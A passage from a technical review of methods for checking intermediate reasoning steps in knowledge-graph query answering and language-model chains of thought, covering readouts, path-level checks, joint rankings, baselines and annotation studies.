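Most of the remaining designs never list candidates. *ConE* (2021) represents a set of entities as a product of cones, which amounts to a range of angles in each dimension. *Conditional Logical Message Passing Transformer for Complex Query Answering* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLMPT, which gives each variable a single vector. Each neighbour of the variable in the query sends it a message that estimates the variable's vector from the neighbour's own vector and the relation between them. A transformer combines these messages to update the vector, and this repeats over several layers. Zhang and colleagues intend the vector to end up close to the entity that solves the query.

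The usual way to read such a vector is to take the nearest entity. Lu and colleagues write this as

V ≈ the entity e with the highest similarity(vector of V, vector of e)

Lu and colleagues compared CLMPT with LVSA, their own vector-based model, by reading out the entity nearest to each model's intermediate vector. In one example, both models correctly answered Cisco, but the entity nearest to CLMPT's intermediate vector was a music album when it should have been an economic sector, such as computers. Lu and colleagues conclude that CLMPT's reasoning was flawed. They may be right, but the readout could also be at fault.

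The trouble is that one vector often has to stand for many entities. Var2Vec, a simpler model from Wang, Chen and Cuenca Grau, in *Efficient Embeddings of Logical Variables for Query Answering over Incomplete Knowledge Graphs*, makes this easy to see. Wang and colleagues train a single matrix W to turn the vectors of a head and a relation into the vector of the tail:

vector of V = W × [vector of the head, vector of the relation]

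If a head and relation have several correct tails, W still produces one vector. Training penalises its distance from each tail, so the vector tends to lie between them. When several links in the query lead to the same variable, Var2Vec computes a vector for each link and averages them.

The entity nearest to such a midpoint may not be a correct one. On a map, the point halfway between the centres of France and Austria is in Switzerland. Suppose a painter has lived in France and Austria, and the question asks which currency those countries use. A model could represent "France or Austria" by a point between them, and its second hop could have learned to map that whole area to the euro. The answer would be right, and the model would have represented the countries reasonably well. But the nearest-entity readout would return Switzerland, which does not use the euro, and the checker would mark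 the step as false. The same thing can happen with learned vectors in a space with a thousand dimensions.

Regions have a similar problem. A cone that covers 200 diseases has no single value, and the entity closest to its centre may not be one of the 200. Even if it is, it may not fit the answer. ConE and CLMPT compute their intermediate state once per query, so the nearest entity is the same for every answer. In the *8 Women* query, the readout would have to return the same actress, either Deneuve or Huppert, for every film, and it would fail for any film with only the other. If a query has two intermediate variables, the entities nearest to each may not be connected. This may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found that ConE almost never produced a valid path.

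The similarity measure also affects which entity comes out as nearest to a variable. Lu and colleagues define similarity for LVSA as the dot product of the two vectors, which grows with the length of the entity's vector as well as with how closely their directions match. An entity with an unusually long vector can therefore come out as nearest to many unrelated variables.

A vector model may thus fail a check because it represented the wrong entities, or because it represented the right ones in a way that the readout can't recover. A passed check is more informative, because a random guess among 14,505 entities would rarely be right unless a large share of them were correct.

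Evaluators can partly separate the two explanations by looking at queries where the graph contains only one correct value for the variable. The vector then has to represent only one entity, so a failure is more likely to come from the model. If accuracy is good on those queries and drops as the number of correct values rises, the readout is the most likely cause. This test is not conclusive, because queries with many possible intermediate entities are also harder to answer.

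Another approach is to have the model itself name entities as it reasons. In *Neural-Symbolic Entangled Framework for Complex Query Answering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier work neglected intermediate entities, which let errors build up from hop to hop. After each hop, their model, ENeSy, compares its vector with every entity and converts the similarities into probabilities. It adds the entities reached by the graph's recorded links, then builds the vector for the next hop from the combined list. An evaluator can read this list directly, and unlike a nearest entity computed afterwards, the list is used in the next hop.

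Xu and colleagues compared ENeSy's vectors with those of RotatE, the plain link predictor it builds on, after training both on single links from FB15k-237. Their one-hop MRRs were similar, at 41.9% for ENeSy and 42.8% for RotatE, but on three-hop chains ENeSy scored 7.1% and RotatE 3.3%. Returning to named entities after each hop therefore seems to stop some errors from building up, although part of the gain may come from the recorded links that ENeSy adds to the list.

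### What enumeration costs

Listing candidates takes more computation than carrying a vector, and the simplest method, trying every combination of entities, is impractical. For a 3p query on FB15k-237, it would require scoring 14,505³, or about 3 trillion, paths.

QTO avoids this because the best V₁ for a given V₂ doesn't depend on the final answer. It can score the best route to each V₂ once and reuse that score for every answer. The two later hops each take at most 14,505², or about 210 million, multiplications, and their total is about 7,000 times smaller than the number of paths. Each extra hop adds at most another 210 million multiplications instead of multiplying the work by 14,505. For the queries QTO accepts, its cost is therefore not exponential in the number of variables, contrary to Lu and colleagues' description.

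The shortcut works only for tree-shaped queries. QTO can't handle a query with a loop, such as one for actors who appeared in a film directed by their spouse. The spouse and the film must both match the same actor, so QTO can't choose the best value for each separately. It also can't handle queries with more than one answer variable.

QTO is quick once its tables are ready. Bai and colleagues timed three solvers on FB15k-237, using one graphics card:

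| Milliseconds per query | 2p | 3p |
|---|---|---|
| CQD | 24.8 | 37.6 |
| GNN-QE | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| QTO | 7.6 | 13.6 |

The tables take the most time and memory because QTO scores every possible triple in advance, which Arakelyan and colleagues had ruled out. The scoring took 7 minutes for FB15k-237 and 7 hours for NELL995, which has 63,361 entities. To fit the FB15k-237 tables into memory, Bai and colleagues set every score below 0.0002 to zero. About 1% of the entries remained, and they still took up 20 gigabytes. The cut also removed 0.9% of the true triples that the benchmark hides from the model, so the backward pass can never return a path through them. On a graph with a million entities, each relation's table would have a trillion entries before trimming.

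The time and memory CQD-Beam needs depend on k, the number of candidates it keeps. With k = 64, a 2p query produces up to 4,096 pairs, and another hop multiplies this by 64. Lu and colleagues found that its speed fell almost ten times faster on 3p queries than on 2p queries as k increased. At k = 512, it ran out of memory on the longer queries on a 24-gigabyte card. Wang and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because a batch of 5,000 NELL995 queries exceeded the memory of their 12-gigabyte card. A smaller k saves time and memory but discards more of the entities that an evaluator would want to see.

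Vectors avoid most of this. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an intermediate vector has a fixed size, while a list of scores for every entity grows with the graph. Lu and colleagues used vectors with 1,000 complex components, or 2,000 real numbers, whereas a fuzzy set for NELL995 has 63,361 numbers. ConE was only slightly slower on 3p queries than on 2p queries, although CLMPT's speed fell by 55.4%. The nearest-entity readout also takes little computation, since it only compares one vector with each entity in the graph.

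Speed matters less for evaluation than for everyday use, because an evaluator can work with a sample of queries and let them run slowly. But using QTO to explain answers from a fast vector model such as CLMPT would not reveal which entities, if any, CLMPT's vectors stood for. QTO's backward pass would return a path to CLMPT's answer, and that path might well be true, but it would come from QTO's scores.

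## Scoring each variable and the whole path

Once a readout has named an entity for every variable, an evaluator can check each entity separately or check the whole path. The two checks can give very different results. Lu and colleagues did both for LVSA and CLMPT on three-hop queries. On NELL995, the models were within 2 points of each other on answers and on single variables, but almost 19 points apart on whole paths.

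### Two checks on a three-hop query

Here again is the 3p query:

?T : ∃V₁, V₂ . r₁(a, V₁) ∧ r₂(V₁, V₂) ∧ r₃(V₂, T)

Suppose that the readout gives e₁ for V₁ and e₂ for V₂, and that the model's top answer is t. A variable-level check puts one intermediate entity into the query and leaves the other variables open. The entity e₁ passes if this is true:

∃V₂, T . r₁(a, e₁) ∧ r₂(e₁, V₂) ∧ r₃(V₂, T)

and e₂ passes if this is true:

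∃V₁, T . r₁(a, V₁) ∧ r₂(V₁, e₂) ∧ r₃(e₂, T)

An entity therefore needs a link back to the anchor and a path forward to some answer. An entity that leads to no answer fails, even if the first hop was right.

The path-level check fills in every variable at once:

r₁(a, e₁) ∧ r₂(e₁, e₂) ∧ r₃(e₂, t)

If these three facts hold, e₁ and e₂ must each pass their own check, because the rest of the path supplies the missing entities. So on a given set of queries, the share of valid paths can't be higher than the share of valid entities for either variable, and it can be much lower.

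Precision at K suits these checks because the query requires only that some V exists:

Precision at K = (number of valid entities among the first K) / K

With K = 1, precision is the share of queries whose top entity is valid. MRR and Hits at K instead average over the valid entities, scoring each by its rank. Suppose a variable has two valid entities, and the model ranks one first and the other fifth after filtering. Precision at 1 is 1, but Hits at 1 is 0.5 and MRR is 0.6, because both penalize the model for the second entity's rank even though it needed only one valid entity. But at larger K, precision is limited when a variable has few valid entities. If it has only one, precision at 10 can't exceed 10%.

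### Two valid variables and a broken path

Consider this question: which countries contain the birthplace of someone who won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics?

?T : ∃V₁, V₂ . winner(1903 prize, V₁) ∧ birthplace(V₁, V₂) ∧ country(V₂, T)

Henri Becquerel, Pierre Curie and Marie Curie shared the prize. The two men came from Paris and Marie Curie from Warsaw, so the correct answers are France and Poland. Suppose that a model's top entities are Becquerel, Warsaw and Poland:

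| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ = Becquerel | passes | he won, and his birthplace, Paris, is in France |
| V₂ = Warsaw | passes | it is Marie Curie's birthplace, and it is in Poland |
| T = Poland | passes | it is a correct answer |
| Whole path | fails | Becquerel did not come from Warsaw |

Warsaw is reachable only from Marie Curie, so the middle link of the chain is invalid. The three winners, two cities and two countries form 12 combinations. Every entity in them is correct when checked separately, but only three combinations are valid paths. A model that picked at random from the correct entities for each variable would score 100% on both variables and on the answer, but 25% on paths.

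### How LVSA computes its variables

LVSA (Logic-constrained Vector Symbolic Architecture) relies on Skolem functions, an idea from logic. A Skolem function replaces the statement that some winner V₁ exists with a function that takes the prize and returns a winner. A second function takes that winner and returns a birthplace. LVSA trains neural networks to approximate these functions, with vectors as inputs and outputs.

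On a 3p query, it works like this:

1. LVSA multiplies the anchor's vector by the vector for r₁, component by component. The result is a first estimate of what r₁ leads to.
2. It builds another vector by running the next relation, r₂, backwards. This one represents the kind of entity that r₂ can start from. In the Nobel query, that would be people with a birthplace.
3. A small neural network combines these two vectors into a vector for V₁.
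4. LVSA repeats the procedure with V₁, r₂ and r₃ to get a vector for V₂.
5. It multiplies the vector for V₂ by the one for r₃ and ranks all entities by their similarity to the result.

If several links lead to the same variable, LVSA averages their vectors and rescales the average.

The backward vector in step 2 depends on the next relation but not on any particular answer. As with ConE and CLMPT, the readout therefore returns the same V₁ for France and Poland, even though these two answers require different winners.

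LVSA is trained to score known answers higher than other entities. Training first fits the entity and relation vectors on single links, then freezes them and trains the small networks on 2p and 3p queries. Neither stage provides the correct intermediate entities. Freezing the entity vectors may make the intermediate vectors easier to read, since the networks have to work with fixed entity positions, but Lu and colleagues did not test this separately.

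CLMPT, by contrast, updates the vectors of all variables together over several rounds, so it has no fixed order of steps from anchor to answer.

### Results for LVSA, CLMPT and ConE

Lu and colleagues labeled each variable with its nearest entity and ran both checks on 3p queries. The table also lists the models' ordinary answer scores. All figures are MRRs in percent.

| Dataset | Model | V₁ | V₂ | Path | Answer |
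|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | LVSA | 60.2 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 32.0 |
| FB15k | CLMPT | 63.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 | 33.9 |
| FB15k-237 | LVSA | 52.4 | 31.5 | 34.4 | 12.1 |
| FB15k-237 | CLMPT | 49.3 | 23.8 | 19.0 | 11.3 |
| NELL995 | LVSA | 61.7 | 47.1 | 57.6 | 18.9 |
| NELL995 | CLMPT | 62.3 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 18.4 |

The NELL995 results are the strongest evidence for checking whole paths. CLMPT scores slightly higher than LVSA on V₁ and 2 points lower on V₂, and their answer scores differ by half a point, but CLMPT's path score is 18.7 points lower. CLMPT seems to find valid entities about as often as LVSA does, but those entities form a valid path less often. On FB15k, CLMPT scores higher than LVSA on answers but lower on paths, so their ranking depends on the metric.

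Another version of the paper scores the checks by precision and includes ConE. Its path scores on FB15k-237 are 50.3% for LVSA, 30.1% for CLMPT and 0.4% for ConE. The answer MRRs on the same graph are much closer, at 12.1%, 11.3% and 11.0% for 3p queries and 15.8%, 13.7% and 12.8% for 2p queries. ConE ranks three-hop answers almost as well as CLMPT but hardly ever yields a valid path. Because the nearest-entity readout is a poor fit for ConE's regions, the path score doesn't mean that 99.6% of ConE's reasoning is wrong.

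In the Cisco example, which both LVSA and CLMPT answered correctly, LVSA's intermediate entity was "Computer", a valid economic sector, and CLMPT's was the music album. An answer-only metric would score the two models equally here, but a check of the intermediate variable would pass only LVSA. This is one selected example, but the averages for two-hop queries show the same pattern. On NELL995, Hits at 1 for the intermediate variable was 63.1% for LVSA and 56.6% for CLMPT, although their answer MRRs were nearly equal, at 22.2% and 22.1%.

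Lu and colleagues also conclude that CLMPT gets substantially worse at deeper steps, but so does LVSA. From V₁ to V₂ on FB15k-237, CLMPT loses 25.5 points and LVSA loses 20.9. Part of the drop may come from the metric. Each valid V₁ can lead to several valid entities for V₂, and MRR falls if the model ranks some of them low.

### Path scores that look too high

Some of these scores are inconsistent with their apparent definitions. A valid path always has a valid V₂, so the path score should never exceed the score for V₂. LVSA's path score does so on all three datasets, by more than 10 points on NELL995. The precision results have the same problem. On FB15k, LVSA's path score for 2p queries is 69.9%, but the score for the only intermediate variable in those queries is 50.9%.

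The most likely explanation is that the variable score averages over all valid entities, while the path check uses only the top one. The example with ranks one and five showed that a model can rank a valid entity first and still get only 0.5 for Hits at 1. Elsewhere, Lu and colleagues report LVSA's Hits at 1 for the same variable on FB15k as 50.7%, almost identical to 50.9%, so the column labelled as precision may actually show Hits at 1.

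They may also have scored paths on a smaller set of queries, but their description of the checks isn't enough to tell. It's also unclear how MRR applies to paths. MRR needs a ranked list of paths, but they describe only one path per query, which the evaluator builds from the top entities and which either holds or doesn't.

Until this is cleared up, it isn't safe to subtract one column from another, for example to count the paths that failed because of V₂. Comparing two models within a column is safer, provided both went through the same procedure.

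The path scores are also far above the answer scores, even though a valid path proves its answer. On FB15k-237, LVSA has a path score of 34.4% and an answer MRR of 12.1%. This is probably because the answer metric is stricter. It counts only hard answers and penalizes each one that the model ranks low. The path check, as Lu and colleagues describe it, uses the highest-scoring answer, which can be an easy one with a complete path in the training graph.

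A high path score may therefore come largely from recalling known links. Gregucci and colleagues found that even paths to hard answers usually contain such links. An evaluator who wants to measure reasoning over missing facts should start from a hard answer and break down path scores, like answer scores, by the number of missing links.

QTO's path accuracy is not comparable with these figures either. Bai and colleagues searched for the best path to each answer already known to be correct, whereas a path in Lu and colleagues' check can fail because its answer is wrong.

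### What passes from one step to the next

Lu and colleagues write that LVSA's step-by-step computation provides "causal traceability". The claim has some merit because LVSA computes V₂ from V₁ and the answer from V₂, so changing the vector for V₁ could change everything after it. Because the order of the steps is known, an evaluator can also look for the first variable that fails its check, which is harder to do in CLMPT.

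But LVSA uses a vector for the next step, not the entity that the evaluator reads from it. In the Cisco example, the readout labelled this vector "Computer" afterwards because that was its nearest neighbour. The vector may lie some distance from the vector for "Computer", and it may contain information about other sectors or about what the next relation needs. Any of this could have produced the answer.

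To show that the named entity matters, one would have to replace the vector with the one for "Computer" and check whether LVSA still outputs Cisco, then substitute a different sector and check whether the output changes to a company in that sector. Lu and colleagues ran neither test. Their scores show how often the vectors lie near valid entities, and the computation graph shows that the vectors feed into the answer, but neither result shows that the answer depends on the entity named by the readout.

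### Marginal and joint rankings

The path check in Lu and colleagues' evaluation picks the best entity for each variable separately, then requires the choices to fit together. Entities chosen separately may not fit together, which is also a difficulty in work on queries with several answer variables. *EFOk-CQA* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 741 query types, some of which have pairs as answers. One example is to find two people who are colleagues and co-authors, were born in the same country, and include exactly one winner of the Fields Medal. Separate lists of suitable first and second people would not answer this query, because they would not show which people go together.

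In an ordinary query, the symbol ∃ lets a solver forget the intermediate entities once it has the answer. Yin and colleagues point out that this makes such queries easier than problems in which the solver has to keep track of every variable. The Nobel query becomes one of those harder problems if we remove the symbol and ask for all three variables:

?V₁, V₂, T : winner(1903 prize, V₁) ∧ birthplace(V₁, V₂) ∧ country(V₂, T)

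Its answers are complete paths. There are three of them, although the original query has only two answers.

A marginal ranking sorts the candidates for one variable regardless of the choices for the others, while a joint ranking sorts whole combinations of candidates. Path checks should evaluate the joint ranking, but there are usually too many combinations to score them all. Yin and colleagues therefore defined three scores that start from a separate ranked list for each variable.

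The marginal score is the easiest. It computes an ordinary metric such as Hits at 10 for each variable and averages the results. The multiply score gives a correct combination credit only if each of its entities is in the top ten of its own list. The joint score estimates where the combination would rank among all possible ones. It adds up the ranks of the k entities, counting first place as 0, to get a total R, and sorts combinations by this total. The estimated position is then

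C(R + k, k) = (R + 1)(R + 2) … (R + k) / k!

If both entities in a pair come second, R, the sum of their ranks counted from zero, is 2, and the pair's estimated position is 6. The estimated position is 10 for R = 3 and 15 for R = 4, so a pair reaches the top ten only if R is at most 3. With three variables, the limit is 2.

These are some of the average Hits at 10 for two-variable queries on FB15k-237, in percent. FIT is a search method related to QTO.

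| Model | Marginal | Multiply | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConE | 47.7 | 21.5 | 5.3 |
| CQD | 42.8 | 21.0 | 6.4 |
| FIT | 54.3 | 29.2 | 6.4 |

CQD has the lowest marginal score of the six models in the study but ties with FIT for the highest joint score, so a model's rank on single variables is an unreliable guide to its rank on combinations.

Even the joint score can't show which entities belong together, because it uses only their separate ranks. If a model ranks Paris above Warsaw in its list of birthplaces, the formula ranks (Marie Curie, Paris) above (Marie Curie, Warsaw), and it ranks Paris above Warsaw for every other person too.

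*Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries* (Fei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of the problem. If the correct pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 4), the candidates are 1 and 2 for the first variable and 3 and 4 for the second. These lists can't rule out (1, 4) or (2, 3). (The paper has (1, 2) instead of (1, 4), which must be a slip, since 2 is not a candidate for the second variable.) Passing the separate checks is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a pair to be correct.

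Their method, NS3, uses the separate lists only to narrow the search. To find pairs, it works as follows:

1. NS3 solves one query for each answer variable, treating the other variable as an unnamed intermediate one.
2. It keeps the most promising entities for each variable, up to a fixed budget.
3. It merges the two variables into one, whose possible values are pairs of the remaining entities.
4. It scores each pair against the links in the query, including any link between its two members.

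For queries with three variables, NS3 first merges the two with the fewest likely candidates, then adds the third. Because it scores combinations directly, it can give (Marie Curie, Warsaw) a high score and (Becquerel, Warsaw) a low one.

Fei and colleagues compared this with a version of NS3 that ranks each variable separately and estimates the joint rank from those ranks. Both versions use the same search method, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of scoring combinations directly. The figures are Hits at 10, in percent, averaged over 14 query types.

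| Dataset | Estimated from separate ranks | Ranked jointly |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| FB15k | 20.4 | 47.2 |
| NELL995 | 17.4 | 28.0 |

The joint version is roughly twice as good on the first two datasets, but it is still far from reliable. Its Hits at 10 is 13.8% on the three-variable queries of FB15k-237.

Narrowing the lists also eliminates some correct combinations. With the budget that Fei and colleagues chose for NELL995, 95.8% of the correct combinations kept all their entities. NS3 can't recover the other 4.2%, however well it scores the combinations that remain. A larger budget would save some of them, but the search would take longer.

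NS3 ranks whole combinations, so precision at K for its paths is the share of the first K that hold. For a vector model such as CLMPT, the evaluator has only a separate reading for each variable, so a failed path check has at least two possible causes. The model may have connected Becquerel to Warsaw, or its vectors may represent several winners and cities at once, and the readout may have taken Becquerel from one valid path and Warsaw from another.

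Reading the variables in order could help to tell these apart in models that compute them one after another, such as LVSA. The evaluator first names V₁, then replaces its vector with that of the named entity and lets the model recompute V₂. With V₁ set to Becquerel, V₂ should change from Warsaw to Paris. If it stays on Warsaw, the error is in the second hop. Because this procedure changes the model's computation, its path score should appear alongside the original score rather than replace it.

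### What to compare a path score with

A path score of 30% or 50% is hard to judge without knowing what a much simpler method would score. The link predictor's own confidence in a path can't replace that comparison. El Harzli, Badreddine and Besold (2023) examined this confidence on two-hop queries from FB15k in *What's Wrong with Gradient-based Complex Query Answering?*. For each answer, whether correct or picked at random, they tried all 14,951 entities as the intermediate variable and kept the one that gave the highest combined score.

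On a scale from 0 to 1, the best path to a random answer typically scored only about 0.001 below the best path to a correct one. For the wrong answers that the best method returned, the difference was about 0.0001. A search can therefore find a convincing intermediate entity for almost any answer. This result comes from one link predictor on one dataset, and another predictor might separate true and false paths more clearly.

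El Harzli and colleagues also tried a more lenient metric, which counts an answer as correct if its best path scores at least as high as the best path to a known correct answer. They applied it to CQD-CO, a version of CQD that adjusts vectors to maximise the score instead of searching through a list of entities. CQD-CO got 40% on this metric and 30% on Hits at 3. They conclude that Hits at 3 underestimates such methods. The lenient metric is reasonable for measuring how well a method maximises the link predictor's score, but it would be circular as a check on steps, because a false path passes whenever the link predictor rates it highly enough.

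Evaluating a path requires comparing it with the graph and comparing the resulting score with baselines. Lu and colleagues compare their models only with each other.

An obvious baseline picks a random entity of the right type for each variable. The type can come from the training graph. For V₁, the candidates would be all entities that appear somewhere as a tail of r₁ and as a head of r₂. The chance of passing a variable-level check is then

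chance = (number of valid candidates) / (number of candidates)

Suppose that a graph has 40 economic sectors and 10 of them are valid for a query. A random sector passes 25% of the time. If a model's top entity is valid for 40% of such queries, it has covered only a fifth of the distance from chance to a perfect score:

(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

The same 40% would look excellent compared with a random choice from the entire graph. The comparison by type also distinguishes picking the wrong economic sector from the worse error of picking something that isn't a sector, as CLMPT did with a music album.

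To get a random baseline for whole paths, the evaluator draws a random entity of the right type for every variable, including the answer, and counts how often all the links hold. The rate will usually be close to zero on long chains, so beating it proves little. A stronger baseline ignores the anchor, which is the entity given in the question, and always picks the most common entities for each relation, such as the United States for a country. A model that does no better than this may be relying on what the relations usually lead to rather than on the anchor.

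Plain lookup in the training graph is an essential baseline wherever easy answers count toward the score, because it returns a valid path for every query that has an easy answer, without predicting anything. If more than 50.3% of the queries in a test have an easy answer, lookup alone would beat a path score of 50.3%.

Another baseline measures how often individually valid entities form a valid path by chance. The evaluator takes the queries where the model's answer and intermediate entities all pass their own checks, and replaces each entity with a random one that would also pass. In the Nobel query, this gives a valid path 25% of the time. If the model's own paths are valid no more often than the random ones on these queries, the model is finding valid entities without connecting them.

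## Checking the written steps of language models

Language models can write out their reasoning as a chain of thought. The model names its intermediate entities in the text, so an evaluator doesn't need a readout to find them. But sentences are harder to check than triples. A sentence can contain several claims or none, refer to a person only as "he", or leave out a link that readers fill in without noticing.

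Take a question from the benchmark 2WikiMultiHopQA: who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter? Suppose that a model writes, "His father was the 6th Earl, also called John Cecil. The 6th Earl was the son of John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter." Checking this text takes four stages:

1. Split the text into steps that each make one claim.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, often as a triple such as (John Cecil, 7th Earl; father; John Cecil, 6th Earl). "His" has to become the 7th Earl, and the three John Cecils have to stay separate.
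3. Compare each claim with a source of truth, which can be a set of text passages, a knowledge graph or the benchmark's gold chain.
4. Test whether the steps join into a single path from the question to the answer.

Another language model often does some or all of the checking, and its mistakes can make a sound chain of steps fail or a faulty one pass.

### Supporting sentences and evidence triples

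Early benchmarks required a second output that was easy to score, instead of free text. For *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers wrote about 113,000 questions, most of which need two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer, and marked the sentences that lead to each answer, called supporting facts. To answer one question, a model must name the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun, and the workers marked five supporting sentences from two articles.

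A system has to return both the answer and the supporting sentences, and its joint exact match is the share of questions where both are exactly right. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) lists scores for the original baseline and a later system called QFE. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) lists them for a third system, Qi-2019. The last column is calculated from the other two.

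| System | Answer exact match (%) | Joint exact match (%) | Right answers with a wrong set of sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.44 | 11.56 | 74 |
| Qi-2019 | 49.48 | 22.28 | 55 |
| QFE | 53.70 | 35.40 | 34 |

The last column overstates the problem, because one extra sentence makes a set wrong. But a correct set doesn't prove much either. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) repeats an earlier objection that choosing sentences is only a yes-or-no classification and can't test reasoning. In the John Cecil example, one sentence names both of the 7th Earl's parents and his mother's father, so a system that followed the wrong side of the family would still mark it.

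Their benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, therefore also asks for the triples that connect the question to the answer. The joint score multiplies the precision of the three outputs (the share of what the system returned that is right) and, separately, their recall (the share of the right items that it returned):

P = P(answer) × P(sentences) × P(triples)

R = R(answer) × R(sentences) × R(triples)

Joint F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

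Suppose a system gives the right grandfather, marks both supporting sentences plus one irrelevant one, and gets one of its two triples right. Its joint precision P is 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and its joint recall R is 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, so its joint F1 is 0.4, although the answer alone would score 1.

### Matching written steps to a graph

Chains of thought brought back the problem of checking free text. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) matched the written steps of six language models to triples in Freebase, using 3,234 multi-hop questions from two datasets, Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) and GrailQA. The prompts contained worked examples in a structured format, so each step the models wrote nearly always corresponded to one triple.

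For each step, the method searches Freebase for triples with a similar meaning. It turns the step and each triple into vectors, then computes

match = (similarity of the two vectors + head match + tail match) / 3

The head and tail matches measure, from 0 to 1, how closely wording in the step matches the names of the triple's two entities. The method counts a chain as having a factual error if any step's match is below 0.7. It then checks whether the triples connect and whether the final answer is right.

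The threshold is a weak test of the relation. If both entities in a step match exactly, a vector similarity of 0.1 for the relation is enough to meet the threshold, because (0.1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.7. A step with Justin Bieber as the father of Jeremy Bieber could match the triple in which Jeremy is Justin's father.

Here are the scores for four of the models, as F1 in percent:

| Model | CWQ answers | CWQ chains | GrailQA answers | GrailQA chains |
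|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.45 | 25.18 | 16.35 | 2.12 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.50 | 15.92 | 18.26 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 49.80 | 33.98 | 22.05 | 2.88 |
| ChatGPT | 49.85 | 37.13 | 23.69 | 4.17 |

Across all six models, answer scores exceeded chain scores by an average of 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA. A chain counts as valid only if it ends on the right answer, so the gap roughly measures how often a model was right without a valid chain. By this estimate, ChatGPT lacked a valid chain for about a quarter of its right answers on CWQ and more than four-fifths on GrailQA.

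Some of the gap comes from the checker's errors. Two experts judged the reconstructed paths for 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses. The checker had accepted 83.88% of the paths they considered sound, and 95.42% of the paths it accepted were sound. If these rates hold for the whole dataset, ChatGPT's chain score should be about 42 (37.13 × 0.9542 / 0.8388), which would reduce the gap from 12.7 points to about 7.6.

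The experts' sample included no responses from GrailQA, where the chain scores are so low that the matching may be failing. True steps that are missing from Freebase also count as factual errors.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with model size. This mostly fits the GrailQA results, but on CWQ the gap was slightly smaller for ChatGPT than for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Support and logic

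Steps can also be checked against text passages instead of a graph. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset built from chains written by GPT-3 and two other models, all now several generations old. Five annotators labelled each chain in two tasks. In one, they compared each step that made a factual claim with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. In the other, they judged whether each inference followed from the earlier steps, assuming that all the stated facts were true.

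One chain gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion passes the logic check because it follows from the two figures. The figure for Texas is wrong, and the other task should catch that error.

The main part of REVEAL has 1,002 chains, and only 200 of them are correct throughout. In 77.3% of the chains, there was at least one step that the paragraphs did not fully support, and 18.5% contained a logical error. These figures add up to 95.8%, but only 80% of the chains failed, so most of the chains with a logical error must also have had an unsupported step.

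However, an unsupported step can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that annotators had found no support for, and 21 were true. For 13 of the 21, the paragraph was relevant but the annotator needed further knowledge, such as what the abbreviation ACM stands for. For another six, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. The 77.3% is therefore better read as a rate of missing support than of factual error.

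The annotators often disagreed as well. Their agreement was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18% of the chains into a separate set because each had at least one step with no label that three annotators agreed on. The main figures therefore leave out many of the hardest cases.

REVEAL's rates combine chains that reach right answers with chains that reach wrong ones. *PRO-Step* (2026), which presents a way to train models that search for documents as they reason, reports the rate for right answers alone. Of its model's 474 right answers, 26.8% had at least one flawed step before the final step. Another language model, QwQ-32B, judged the steps, so this figure includes the judge's mistakes. The judge was not told which system had written the steps.

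### Comparing chains with the intended hops

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) compared models' written reasoning chains with the intended ones. They took 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, a harder benchmark with questions of up to four hops. Six models answered each question: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models distilled from R1. People annotated all 1,440 responses and kept 1,080 for analysis, dropping those to questions whose answer was missing from the supplied text.

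Yadav and colleagues count a hop each time the model draws on a new document. They compare the number of hops with the number in the gold chain, then sort the response into one of seven categories:

| Hops compared with the gold chain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Same number | all correct; some incorrect |
| Too few | all correct as far as they go; some incorrect |
| Too many | irrelevant hops after the required ones; irrelevant hops before or among them |
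| Any number | the model misread the question |

Two further labels apply to every response. Coverage records whether the model found all the documents it needed. Overthinking records whether it added details that did not advance the reasoning, or kept rechecking the same entity or relation. An earlier scheme had only four loosely defined labels, such as "faulty", which annotators struggled to tell apart. Their agreement improved a lot once the definitions referred to hops.

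For most models, about 80% of responses on 2WikiMultiHopQA had the right number of hops, with every hop correct. On MuSiQue, the share was 45–65% for the larger models. The share also fell as chains got longer. For the distilled Llama 8B model, it was 53% on two-hop questions, 16% on three-hop and 9% on four-hop. The last figure probably rests on very few cases, since the paper's percentages for four-hop questions (9%, 45% and 73%) all fit a sample of 11 per model.

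The paper gives no single rate for right answers with imperfect chains. It says right answers come almost exclusively from fully correct chains, but it also reports that DeepSeek-R1 had very high accuracy on MuSiQue with far fewer fully correct chains. These statements are hard to reconcile. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly but only 50% of its chains are fully correct, at least 30% of its responses have a right answer and an imperfect chain. The fault can be minor, since one unnecessary document is enough to make a chain imperfect.

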